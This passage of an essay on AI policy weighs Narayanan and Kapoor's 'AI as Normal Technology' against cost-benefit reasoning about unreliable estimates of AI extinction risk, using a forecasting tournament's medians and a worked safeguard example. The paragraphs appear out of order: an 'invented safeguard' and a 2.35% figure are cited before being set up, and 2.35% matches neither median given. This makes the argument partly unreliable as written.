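The usual reply is that a government can't avoid these judgements by refusing to write them down. One that rejects the invented safeguard only because 2.35% is unreliable acts as if the risk were below 2%. A reader who commented on the essay raised a related problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about this.

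Their own recommendation also favours the low end of the range, because it calls for policies that suit many possible estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The invented safeguard fails this test, because it costs 1 unit and prevents almost no loss when the risk is close to zero. Unless it had other benefits, it would fail however high the upper end of the range was.

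AI as Normal Technology has an answer to the first part of this reply. Its argument is about what justifies coercion in a democracy, and a government can demand better evidence before banning something without believing that the risk is low. This answer is most convincing for policies that take something away from people who want to use it, such as restricting the release of open AI systems, and less convincing for policies such as paying for more safety tests. The people exposed to a risk from AI may not have agreed to it, so leaving developers free to create the risk also needs a justification.

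Unreliable estimates can still settle some decisions. The tournament's median probabilities of extinction from AI were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Suppose extinction would be a loss of 100 units and a safeguard would halve its probability. If the safeguard cost 0.1 units, it would be worth buying if the probability of extinction were above 0.2%, and both medians are. If it cost 2 units, it would be worth buying only above 4%, which is higher than both medians. If it cost 1 unit, the threshold would be 2%. The two groups would then disagree, and the government would have to decide whose judgement to trust or how cautious to be.
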